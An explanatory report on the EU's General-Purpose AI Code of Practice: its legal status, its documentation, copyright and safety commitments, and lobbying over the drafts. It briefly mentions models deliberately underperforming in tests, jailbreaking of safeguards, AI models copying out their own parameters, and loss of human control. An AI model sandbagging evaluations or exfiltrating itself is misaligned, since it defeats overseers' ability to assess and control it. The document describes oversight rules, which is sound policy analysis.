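The final text came out on 10 July 2025, nearly ten weeks late. The Commission then asked existing providers to sign before 1 August, although it hadn't yet officially confirmed that the Code was good enough to rely on.

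The Commission issued its adequacy assessment of the Code, Opinion C(2025) 5361, on 1 August, the day before the duties began to apply. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the Commission found that the Code's twelve commitments address matters including cybersecurity, the reporting of serious incidents and the documentation that the Act requires. The AI Board made a separate assessment. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* stresses that the Code remained non-binding after the opinion.

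An adequacy assessment compares the text of a code with the law. It involves no inspection of any company, so it can't show that a signatory has done what it promised. The Commission also completed its assessment of the Code before anyone had used it. The assessment could establish that the Code deals with cybersecurity, for example, but not whether the measures would keep attackers out in practice.

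Under Article 56(6), the Commission and the Board must regularly evaluate whether participants are achieving the Code's objectives. The AI Office must also encourage reviews of the Code "as appropriate", and has said it will hold one at least every two years. The first should take place by the summer of 2027. The Office may propose changes earlier if the technology or the risks change, or if problems emerge during enforcement. A revised code would presumably need a new adequacy assessment before companies could rely on it.

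Since the July 2026 amendment, the Commission makes that assessment alone and the Board only advises, which suggests that the Board should give its opinion first. The order was the reverse for the separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which was assessed before the amendment entered into force. The Commission gave its opinion on 8 July 2026 and the Board endorsed it the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

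### The end of general validity

The original Act let the Commission go further by approving a code through an implementing act and giving it "a general validity within the Union" (earlier wording of Article 56(6), on ai-act-law.eu). This would have required the examination procedure, in which a committee of member-state representatives votes on the Commission's draft.

The Act never defined general validity. On a strong reading, the Code would have become the only accepted way to demonstrate compliance, even for companies that hadn't signed it, and so would have been voluntary in name only. On a weaker reading, the Commission would only have endorsed the Code more formally, and companies could still have used alternatives. The Commission never used its power to grant general validity, so it was never settled which reading was correct.

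Lawmakers removed the option of general validity in the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect three days later, on 27 July, less than a week before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Legal commentary from before that date still describes general validity as an option and is out of date on this point.

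The reason is in recital 41. To make the Act easier to implement, lawmakers wanted the Commission to impose uniform conditions only where "strictly necessary". They reasoned that codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity, so an implementing act to approve them was not strictly needed. They also removed similar powers over the labelling code and over a template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale.

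This is a reasonable argument for letting signatories rely on a code without a formal vote. It is a less convincing reason to abolish general validity, because that power existed to let the Commission give a code more than its usual limited effect. The recital doesn't explain why the Commission should never be able to do so.

The amendment did help clear up an ambiguity. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) refer to an "approved" code, but the only provision of the original Article 56 that mentioned approving a code was the one on general validity. On a literal reading, the Commission would have had to adopt an implementing act before anyone could rely on the Code. The Commission instead treated an adequacy assessment as sufficient in its 2025 guidelines. Lawmakers have now backed that view in recital 41, which states that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". They left the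 word "approved" in the two articles, but it can now hardly mean anything other than "assessed as adequate".

### Common rules

The Commission can still adopt common rules for the duties in Articles 53 and 55. These would also take the form of an implementing act and would apply to every provider. The threat of such rules gave companies a reason to cooperate while the Code was being drafted, since the alternative was rules written by the Commission itself.

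Article 56(9) allows the Commission to adopt common rules in two situations: if a code could not be finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. The first can no longer arise, because the Code was ready in time, but the second might. The Commission found the Code adequate in 2025, but it has to keep evaluating whether the Code achieves its objectives. The date in Article 56(9) appears only in the part about finishing a code, which suggests that the Commission could still find the Code inadequate later and replace it with common rules. A provider might argue that the power was meant for the launch of the system and lapsed once the Code passed its assessment. No court has considered the point.

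Other routes to binding detail are narrower. The Commission can change what technical documentation must contain through delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block. It can also adopt "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. But it can do that only after it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have failed to produce a satisfactory one in time, so it can't adopt them as long as it puts off the request.

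## What does the Code ask of its signatories?

The Code has twelve commitments. One covers documentation, one covers copyright, and the other ten make up the Safety and Security chapter. Each commitment contains measures that set out what a signatory will do. Some measures specify exact details, such as the number of days or the strength of the encryption. Others require whatever is "appropriate" and leave the company to work out what that is.

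### Documentation

The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to complete a full record of a model by the time they release it in the EU. They must update the record as the model changes, keep old versions for ten years after the release, and protect the information from unintended changes.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* lists what to record, though companies can use a different format. It covers the model's design, training, data, energy use, licence and intended uses, and it specifies who may see each item. These are some examples:

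| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | A range, such as 50 to 100 billion | The same range |
| Computing used for training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types of data source, such as web crawling or user data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
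| Methods for detecting bias in the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

Signatories give downstream providers the information intended for them without waiting for a request, but authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office asks, for itself or for a national authority. The Office must state its legal basis and purpose, and can ask only for items that are strictly necessary. The chapter encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the information but does not commit them to it.

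The row on bias matters to firms like the recruitment start-up in the earlier example, whose tool ranked women lower for engineering jobs. The developer would not automatically tell the start-up how it had looked for bias in the training data. But the start-up could ask, because signatories must also give downstream providers any further information they need to understand the model or meet their own legal duties, normally within 14 days. The developer can still protect its trade secrets.

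The form records what a company did but rarely sets a minimum standard. For instance, it calls for a description of the company's methods for detecting bias, "if any", with a recommended length of 200 words. A company with no such methods could say so and still complete the form.

### Copyright

EU law lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of content), unless the rightsholder has reserved that use. The Copyright chapter sets out five measures for a company's copyright policy.

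Under Measure 1.1, signatories commit to writing the policy in a single document, keeping it up to date and making named parts of their organisation responsible for it. Publishing a summary is optional.

Measure 1.2 covers web crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically. Signatories must not get around paywalls or other technical barriers. They must also avoid websites that European courts or public authorities have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale.

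Under Measure 1.3, which covers opt-outs, signatories' crawlers must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. This rule is one of the clearest in the Code because it cites a published technical specification. But the website's owner controls the file, so a photographer whose pictures appear on a newspaper's site can't use it to opt out. Signatories must therefore also respect some other machine-readable opt-outs, such as labels inside an image file. These count only if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are technically workable, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in EU-level discussions. The Commission has started a process to identify them with help from the EU's Intellectual Property Office, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. How much the rule protects the photographer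 depends on the outcome of that process.

Publishers may also worry that opting out of AI training will make them harder to find online. The chapter only "encourages" signatories that run search engines to prevent this.

Measure 1.4 requires signatories to take "appropriate and proportionate" technical steps to stop their models from unlawfully reproducing protected training material, but the chapter sets no test or error rate. Signatories must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms, though for open-source models a warning in the documentation is enough.

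Under Measure 1.5, signatories must give rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain electronically. They must act on complaints "within a reasonable time", but the Code sets no fixed number of days. They may disregard complaints that are manifestly unfounded or that repeat one they have already answered.

The measures on crawling apply to a company's own crawlers and those run on its behalf. If a company trains a model on a dataset that someone else scraped, copyright law still applies, but the copyright chapter sets out no specific steps for checking the dataset. Following the chapter does not amount to complying with copyright law, so a signatory could carry out all five measures and still lose an infringement case in a national court.

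### Writing a safety framework

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to providers of models with systemic risk. Its commitments run roughly in the order a company encounters them, so this section follows one model through them. Alder, the invented company that signed the whole Code, trained its model with 4 × 10^25 operations. In this example, it notified the Commission on 1 June 2026 that the model would cross the threshold, and planned to release it on 15 October.

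Under Commitment 1, Alder needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document that describes how it manages systemic risk across its models. Alder must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, which here means by 29 June. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

In the Framework, Alder has to explain how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it would need at each level of risk, and who is responsible. It must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. It must also disclose whether governments or other outsiders have any influence over decisions to go ahead, though it may answer that they have none.

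While it trains the model, Alder must run quick tests at "trigger points" it chooses, such as each time the total computing used doubles. It must complete a full risk assessment at least once before release. It must then review the Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is no longer adequate. The review must record any time Alder did not follow its own rules, and why.

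The chapter specifies the Framework's headings and dates but gives much less detail on its substance. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, noted that the final Code covers this substance in less detail than earlier drafts did and relies more on general principles. The firm suggested that the Commission might be hoping companies will reach a consensus on the rest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to fill the gap with its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is written for an imaginary developer and based mainly on the Code, but leaves some sections as placeholders.

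### Identifying the risks

Commitment 2 requires Alder to identify the systemic risks from its model. It must always include four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model could make attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials easier or more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
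- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

Alder must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's many examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. Alder must consider these, but it decides which are systemic risks from this model.

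That decision can exclude many risks, because a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced models. Alder might leave out discrimination in hiring, arguing that much weaker models also discriminate. The AI Office could disagree, but Alder makes the initial choice. Alder cannot use the same argument to leave out cyber offence.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the Code's treatment of risk as a compromise between people who wanted to focus on extreme risks and those who wanted equal attention for others, such as risks to fundamental rights. The four risks that signatories must assess are mostly traditional AI safety concerns, and fundamental rights are mentioned only briefly, under manipulation. The compromise favours the first group, because a company can justify not assessing the other risks in depth.

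For every risk it identifies, Alder then writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. It chooses how many to write and how detailed to make them.

### Analysing the risks and bringing in outsiders

Under Commitment 3, Alder gathers background information on each risk, tests the model, works out how it could cause harm, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The tests must be "at least state-of-the-art" and include open-ended exploration, because a fixed list of questions can miss unexpected behaviour.

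The chapter sets fairly demanding standards for testing. When testing for cyber offence, Alder's testers must draw at least as much capability from the model as the relevant attackers could, which may mean giving it extra tools or more computing power. They must use techniques that reduce the chance of the model deliberately underperforming. They should have enough time and, as appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives 20 business days as suitable for most tests.

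The Code is much less demanding about how signatories express the results. Alder can estimate a risk as a probability, a score or simply a word such as "moderate". To make companies' results easier to compare, GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model would help someone cause biological harm. GovAI also found that companies have concentrated their tests on the ordinary public version of a model. They have paid less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which give selected users access that others don't have, even though these programmes can change the risk substantially.

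Alder must also have independent external evaluators test the model. On this point, the Code is stricter than the Act, which does not require outside testing. There are two exceptions:

1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model for the risk in question.
2. The company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified those it found, but failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

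Under the first exception, the new model must score no higher than a reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from differences too small to affect the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The reference can be any model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, if the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A company could therefore skip external testing by comparing its new model with one that never went through the Code's process. The exception would not help Alder if its model is more capable than anything it has released before, but it could help a company releasing a smaller or cheaper version.

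The second exception is harder to assess because it depends on who counts as qualified and independent. Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, technical skill and good information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. They must also not depend financially on the company. The chapter does not specify whether an evaluator that earns half its income from Alder would qualify. The AI Office held a workshop on these questions and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

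After release, Alder must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with minimal safeguards, unless the "similarly safe or safer" exception applies. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules when publishing their findings, and it normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

### Deciding whether the risks are acceptable

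Commitment 4 contains the most important decision in the chapter. Alder may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable under criteria it sets itself. If they are not, it must add safeguards, restrict the release or withhold the model, and then repeat the assessment.

For each of the four mandatory risks, Alder must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For other systemic risks, Alder can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. It must explain why its approach keeps the risks acceptable, and leave an "appropriate" safety margin for errors in its tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. The chapter doesn't set a maximum probability of a disaster or specify a capability too dangerous to release.

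Suppose Alder defines three tiers for cyber offence:

| Tier | What the model can do | What Alder would require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help a beginner exploit known software flaws | Filters on requests and answers |
| 2 | Break into a small, poorly defended network unaided | Access to hacking functions for vetted users only |
| 3 | Break into a well-defended network unaided | No release |

The tests put Alder's model in tier 2, so Alder restricts access. Birch has the same model and has also signed this chapter, but it uses only one tier, for models that can break into a well-defended network unaided. Its model has not reached that tier, so Birch releases it to everyone with ordinary filters. Birch's tier is also based on capabilities, is measurable, and is beyond the model's current level. The AI Office could reject Birch's justification or its safety margin, but it would have to argue its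 case, because the Code sets no fixed threshold that Birch has crossed.

The Code's demands depend heavily on the word "appropriate". In its glossary, the European Commission defines this as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of these models accept as best, so companies' own practices help determine what the Code requires of them.

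In the chapter's recitals, however, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to meet at least the state of the art, which the glossary places beyond best practice. They can use something less advanced only if it conclusively rules out the risk. If researchers develop a better test for cyberattack skills, signatories should generally start using it without waiting for anyone to revise the Code. This does little to improve the tiers, because a better test measures a model's abilities more accurately but doesn't determine how much risk society should accept.

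*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that giving providers so much discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents, which are systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. It also credits the Code with extensive demands on misuse and cybersecurity, and finds that the Act itself covers misuse only thinly.

Leaving the tiers open was reasonable in 2025, for the same reasons as keeping technical detail out of the Act. But the Code could have required all signatories to use the same tiers, updated every year or two. GovAI proposes a step in that direction, with companies linking each capability threshold to a named response. This would make it easier to see when two companies treat the same danger differently.

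### Applying safeguards and security

Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, which make a model less likely to cause harm. They must withstand attempts to get around them, such as "jailbreaking" the model with cleverly worded requests. The chapter lists options such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests and expanding access gradually. None is compulsory, so Alder can combine them as it likes as long as the result is good enough.

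The security rules in Commitment 6 are more concrete. They protect the model's parameters, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The Act requires only "adequate" cybersecurity, but the Code sets a minimum. Alder must protect against a non-state group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. This group would already have major hacking infrastructure but no access to the company.

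Alder must also guard against insiders, including AI models that might try to copy themselves out, and against any "other expected threat actors". These include a foreign intelligence service only if Alder expects one to attack it, taking the model's capabilities into account.

An appendix lists specific measures, including multi-factor authentication, a register of every device that stores the parameters, encryption with at least 256-bit security, background checks on staff who could access the parameters, and reviews of access rights at least every six months. Alder can replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective. An official can directly check compliance with many of these measures, but not with a term like "appropriate safety margin".

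The security commitment does not apply at all if the model is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little that is not already freely available. As downloadable models improve, more companies will be able to use this exemption.

### Filing the Model Report

Under Commitment 7, Alder must write a Safety and Security Model Report before releasing the model and give the AI Office access to it by the day the model goes on the market. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include the relevant test results, a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, the instructions for how the model should behave, and a broad outline of how Alder plans to develop the model over the next six months.

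Along with its test scores, Alder must supply at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test of what testers entered and how the model responded, and more if the Office asks. The examples let officials check, for instance, whether a model failed a hacking task because it lacked the skill or because a software error stopped the test. Alder must also supply any reports by external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

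Under the Code, Alder can release the model without waiting for the AI Office's approval. If the Office considers that Alder is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, which here means about 5 November. It must still submit an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for going ahead with the release and any information on material changes in the wider risk landscape. The model could therefore be in use for three weeks before officials see the detailed test results.

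Alder must update the report if something seriously undermines the report's justification, such as a new way around the safeguards. If Alder itself makes a change that requires an update, such as giving the model powerful new tools, it must reassess the risks and complete the update before that change reaches the market. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed or a more capable one is less than a month away.

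### Assigning responsibility

Commitment 8 concerns how the company is organised. Measure 8.1 requires Alder to divide up four responsibilities for systemic risk. Alder would normally meet this requirement if a board committee oversees risk management, the executives who run research and products own the risks from their work, and a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, handles monitoring. An audit head or similar person would also assure the board that risk management works.

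A company that adopts the arrangement is presumed to have carried out Measure 8.1 of the Code, but only if the arrangement is appropriate for the risks from its models. The company is not presumed to have complied with Article 55, because the Code carries no presumption of conformity.

Measure 8.1 is unusually detailed, but the European Commission found in its October 2026 report that it was the part of Commitment 8 most in need of clarification. The report analyses the measure's wording, context and purpose, and compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries.

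An invented dispute shows why so much interpretation is necessary. Suppose Alder asks its head of research to monitor systemic risk as well. The three methods of interpretation point in different directions:

- **Wording:** The ban on combining these roles appears only in the model arrangement, which is optional. The main rule requires a division of responsibilities that suits the company's structure, so Alder can argue that its choice is allowed.
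- **Context:** The version of the arrangement for smaller companies has no such ban. This suggests that the drafters wanted larger companies to keep the roles apart.
- **Purpose:** Monitoring should catch mistakes that the research team misses or has reasons to ignore. The head of that team is badly placed to do this.

Alder would probably be wise to appoint someone else. But settling who should hold one job took three kinds of legal reasoning, even though the text already contained a model answer. Commitment 4 has no model answer to the far harder question of how much risk is acceptable. Some answers may come from the taskforce that signatories have set up to help apply the Code consistently, which the European Commission's AI Office chairs.

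The rest of Commitment 8 is looser. Alder must provide enough resources and promote a "healthy risk culture". The chapter gives possible signs of such a culture, such as staff reporting in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. Another sign is that the company does not retaliate against employees who give information to the authorities, although EU law on whistleblowers applies separately.

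### Reporting serious incidents

Under Commitment 9, Alder must watch for serious incidents involving its model and report them to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadlines for the initial report run from the day it becomes aware of the model's involvement:

| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
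| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters or the model copying them out itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

These are among the firmest rules in the Code, though it allows for exceptional circumstances. Alder must report an incident even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm. The first report does not have to explain the root cause. Alder must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

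Suppose criminals use Alder's model to break into a hospital's computers, and Alder learns of this on 9 November. It must report the breach by 14 November. If the attack also seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operations, and the hospital counts as critical infrastructure, the deadline is 11 November. Both deadlines run from the day Alder learned of its model's role.

If the hospital stops the attack before it does harm, this may be only a "near miss". Alder must consider near misses when it assesses risk, but the chapter sets no deadline for reporting them. The distinction between near misses and incidents that cause harm matters a good deal for models that behave unexpectedly without causing obvious damage. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable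 under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

### Keeping records and informing the public

Alder must keep detailed descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after release (Commitment 10), and information about serious incidents for at least five years (Commitment 9).

Alder must also keep track of the "key decisions" in its risk assessment and its reasons for choosing particular methods, so that it can show them to the AI Office on request. This requirement partly answers Martino Lena's objection that providers don't have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. A signatory should have a record of such a choice if it was a key decision. But the Office has to know to ask for it, and Alder makes the initial judgment about which decisions were key.

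The public is entitled to much less. Alder must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published. If it concludes that publication is unnecessary, the public may never learn where it set its tiers.

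## Who wrote the Code, and how did the text change between drafts?

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code and made many changes between drafts. One change reduced how much signatories have to publish. The second draft, from December 2024, would have required them to publish their Frameworks and Model Reports, apart from sensitive passages. The final Code requires only summaries, and only where necessary. Large AI companies had lobbied for some of the changes, and critics accused the Commission of letting the industry weaken its own rules.

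### The drafting process

The AI Office began with a public consultation in the summer of 2024 and received 427 responses. Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting on 30 September. The experts then published three drafts and invited comments on each.

| Version | Published | Comments due | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 22 measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 21 commitments, 19 of them on safety |
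| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 18 commitments, 16 of them on safety |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | None | 12 commitments, 10 of them on safety |

The deadlines were short. Participants had two weeks to respond to the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), and they received the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) just before Christmas. They still sent 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

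The AI Office chose experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. The best known was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning. The chairs and vice-chairs were unpaid, and most were at institutions outside the EU, such as Stanford and Oxford. Only the two who wrote the copyright rules were lawyers, which may be one reason the safety chapter later needed so much legal interpretation.

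### Who could decide what

The AI Office ran the process and gave legal advice, but the chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. Unlike the committees that write European standards, the chairs did not have to seek consensus, so they could adopt a rule even if most participants opposed it.

The chairs could not give the Code legal effect, which required an adequacy assessment by the AI Office and the AI Board. The Code would also have had little practical value if no major company had signed it, so the chairs had to consider what companies would sign, even though companies had no vote. Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the working group on transparency and copyright, later wrote that the final text already reflected the red lines of all the key players, because otherwise they could not have signed and approved it within three weeks. This is a notable concession, since Peukert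 helped write the Code and has an interest in defending it.

National governments had less influence. The Board set up its group on general-purpose models only at the end of 2024, after drafting had begun, and no national authority was ready to take part. The chairs consulted members of the European Parliament on each draft, although Article 56 gives Parliament no role.

It is hard to establish why the chairs made particular changes, because they signed declarations that bar them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees. The best public evidence is a series of notes in the third draft, where the chairs explained what they had changed since the second. The final Code has no such notes.

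### Complaints about unequal access

Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the first workshop to 23 October 2024, three weeks before there was a public draft.

The most detailed criticism of this arrangement is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation with LobbyControl. The two campaign groups interviewed people involved in the drafting, some anonymously, and analysed lobbying papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. They found that 15 US companies made up nearly half of the organisations on the reported list for the provider workshops.

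About 350 other organisations had to rely mainly on large online meetings. They submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted answered, but could not speak or write comments during the meetings. Sources told the campaigners that participants never received minutes of the provider workshops, despite a commitment to share them. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. According to one participant, the organisers said at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

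Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the criticism, denying any "structural favouring" and saying that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to accept, because the drafts list provider workshops as a key feature of the process.

Peukert offers a better defence of the separate workshops. Article 56 gives providers a larger role in drafting than civil society. Providers are also the only companies the rules bind, and they know the technology best. He adds that the chairs were free to meet anyone else who asked. These are good reasons for holding the workshops, but they do not explain why other participants could not read the minutes.

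Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber developers, but most participants had little opportunity to speak.

A more serious complaint is that some companies had privileged access to the text in the last few weeks. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote on 30 June, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that the Commission had given a few leading US companies such access, including to the latest text. After publication, five members of Parliament complained in a letter, quoted by Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that most providers had "reportedly" received the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on significant changes to it. If the reports are right, companies could object to specific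 wording that other participants had not seen, during the round for which the chairs gave no public reasons.

The campaigners also objected to the three consultants who supported the AI Office. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works closely with several model providers. The think tank CEPS had large technology companies among its paying members. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported in June 2025 that the campaigners were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman.

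Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. The investigation did not identify any rule that changed because of the consultants, though summaries can influence what a drafter notices. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

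### Lobbying over the text

Companies objected strongly to the second draft. Meta called it "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and its top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Google also cast doubt on whether it would take part. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, another lobbying paper, listed in the German parliament's lobby register, warned of rules that were "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous". In February 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden".

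Companies gained considerable bargaining power by threatening not to sign. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, so the drafters had to offer them enough to persuade them to sign.

The US government also sent the Commission a letter through its mission to the EU. According to press reports, the US called the Code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. The Commission confirmed in late April that it had received the letter. The reports came more than a month after the third draft, so the letter is unlikely to explain the changes in that draft, though it may have affected the final one.

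Businesses also pressed the Commission to delay the Act. Andrews reports that the businesses included technology companies and firms that use their products, and that the Commission refused. The trade association CCIA Europe argued that companies needed more time because the Code had come out so close to the August deadline. The dispute was mainly about when the rules would apply. On the Code's content, the employers' group BusinessEurope told a Swedish ministry that copyright was the "make or break" chapter.

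Those who wanted a stricter Code also lobbied. The European Writers' Council complained to Virkkunen about a "rushed procedure", and authors wanted companies to disclose which individual works they had used for training. In March 2025 members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, expressed "grave concern" that the drafts were watering down the Act, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest. Other groups disliked the drafts but stayed because they feared the text would become weaker without them.

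### From sixteen safety commitments to ten

The number of safety commitments fell from sixteen to ten between the third draft and the final Code. This looks like a large cut, but most of it was reorganisation:

| Commitment in the third draft | Place in the final Code | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk throughout a model's life | Commitment 1 | Merged |
| Checking that the Framework is adequate | Commitment 1 | Merged, with less reporting on models still in development |
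| External assessment | Commitment 3 | Merged and somewhat narrowed |
| No retaliation against workers | Commitment 8 | Weakened |
| Notifying the AI Office | Mainly Commitments 1 and 7 | Merged |
| Documentation, and public transparency (two commitments) | Commitment 10 | Merged, with longer record-keeping but less publication |

The rule on retaliation was weakened the most. In the third draft, signatories promised not to retaliate against any worker who gave the authorities information about systemic risks. The chairs included this promise partly because of concerns that the EU's whistleblower directive does not cover companies with fewer than 50 employees. In the final Code, the absence of retaliation is only one possible sign of a healthy risk culture.

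The rule on publication became weaker in two steps. In the third draft, the chairs required companies to publish information only where this was necessary to assess or mitigate risk. They said this was "to better align with the AI Act", which is plausible because Article 55 contains no general duty to publish safety documents. The final text required only summaries. Members of Parliament complained about last-minute removals on public transparency, so alignment with the Act may explain the first step better than the second.

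Some rules became stricter. The third draft would have let companies discard most safety documentation a year after retiring a model, while the final Code requires them to keep it for at least ten years after release. The minimum period for keeping incident records rose from 12 months in the second draft to 36 in the third and five years in the final text. The third draft required companies to update Model Reports only when the risks changed materially, but the chairs later added a requirement to update them every six months for a company's most capable models.

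Counting commitments also misses one of the most important changes, because the chairs made it within a commitment. The second draft would have required companies to define their risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". This might have stopped Alder and Birch, in the earlier example, from treating the same model differently.

The chairs removed the requirement in the third draft because it contradicted the flexibility that companies otherwise had in defining tiers. They could instead have resolved the contradiction by reducing that flexibility, and the Act did not require either solution. The change suited companies, but Corporate Europe Observatory does not link it to a particular company's request, and the public evidence does not show that companies caused it.

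### Four changes across the drafts

Four other parts of the text show more clearly what the chairs changed:

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | Independent expert assessments | External assessment, with an exemption for similar models | External assessment, with more exemptions | External testing, with two exceptions |
| Key performance indicators | Planned | Preliminary examples | Removed | None |
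| Large-scale discrimination | One of six named systemic risks | On the mandatory list | On the optional list | Companies must consider it but may conclude that it is not a systemic risk |
| Datasets bought or obtained from others | Copyright checks before signing a contract | Copyright checks | Reasonable efforts to find out whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No specific measure |

A change that follows lobbying may have another cause. Lobbying is a more likely cause if companies asked for that particular change and the chairs had no reason under the Act to make it.

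### External evaluation

The Act does not require outside testing, so companies had a legal argument for leaving it out of the Code. The chairs kept it in every version but gave companies more ways to avoid it.

The second draft let a company skip external assessment before release if its model was similar enough to an existing one. In the third draft, the chairs defined similarity and added an exemption for models derived from one that had passed the Code's process, such as a smaller version of that model. They also gave companies until November 2025 to start using external assessors. A company could reject an assessor who would not protect its trade secrets, even if that left it without one.

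In their notes, the chairs attributed these concerns only to "stakeholders". The worry about trade secrets almost certainly came from providers, since the secrets are theirs. A nonprofit representative also told the campaigners that the industry had resisted external evaluation. But the shortage of qualified assessors was real, and the Commission acknowledged it in its own guidelines.

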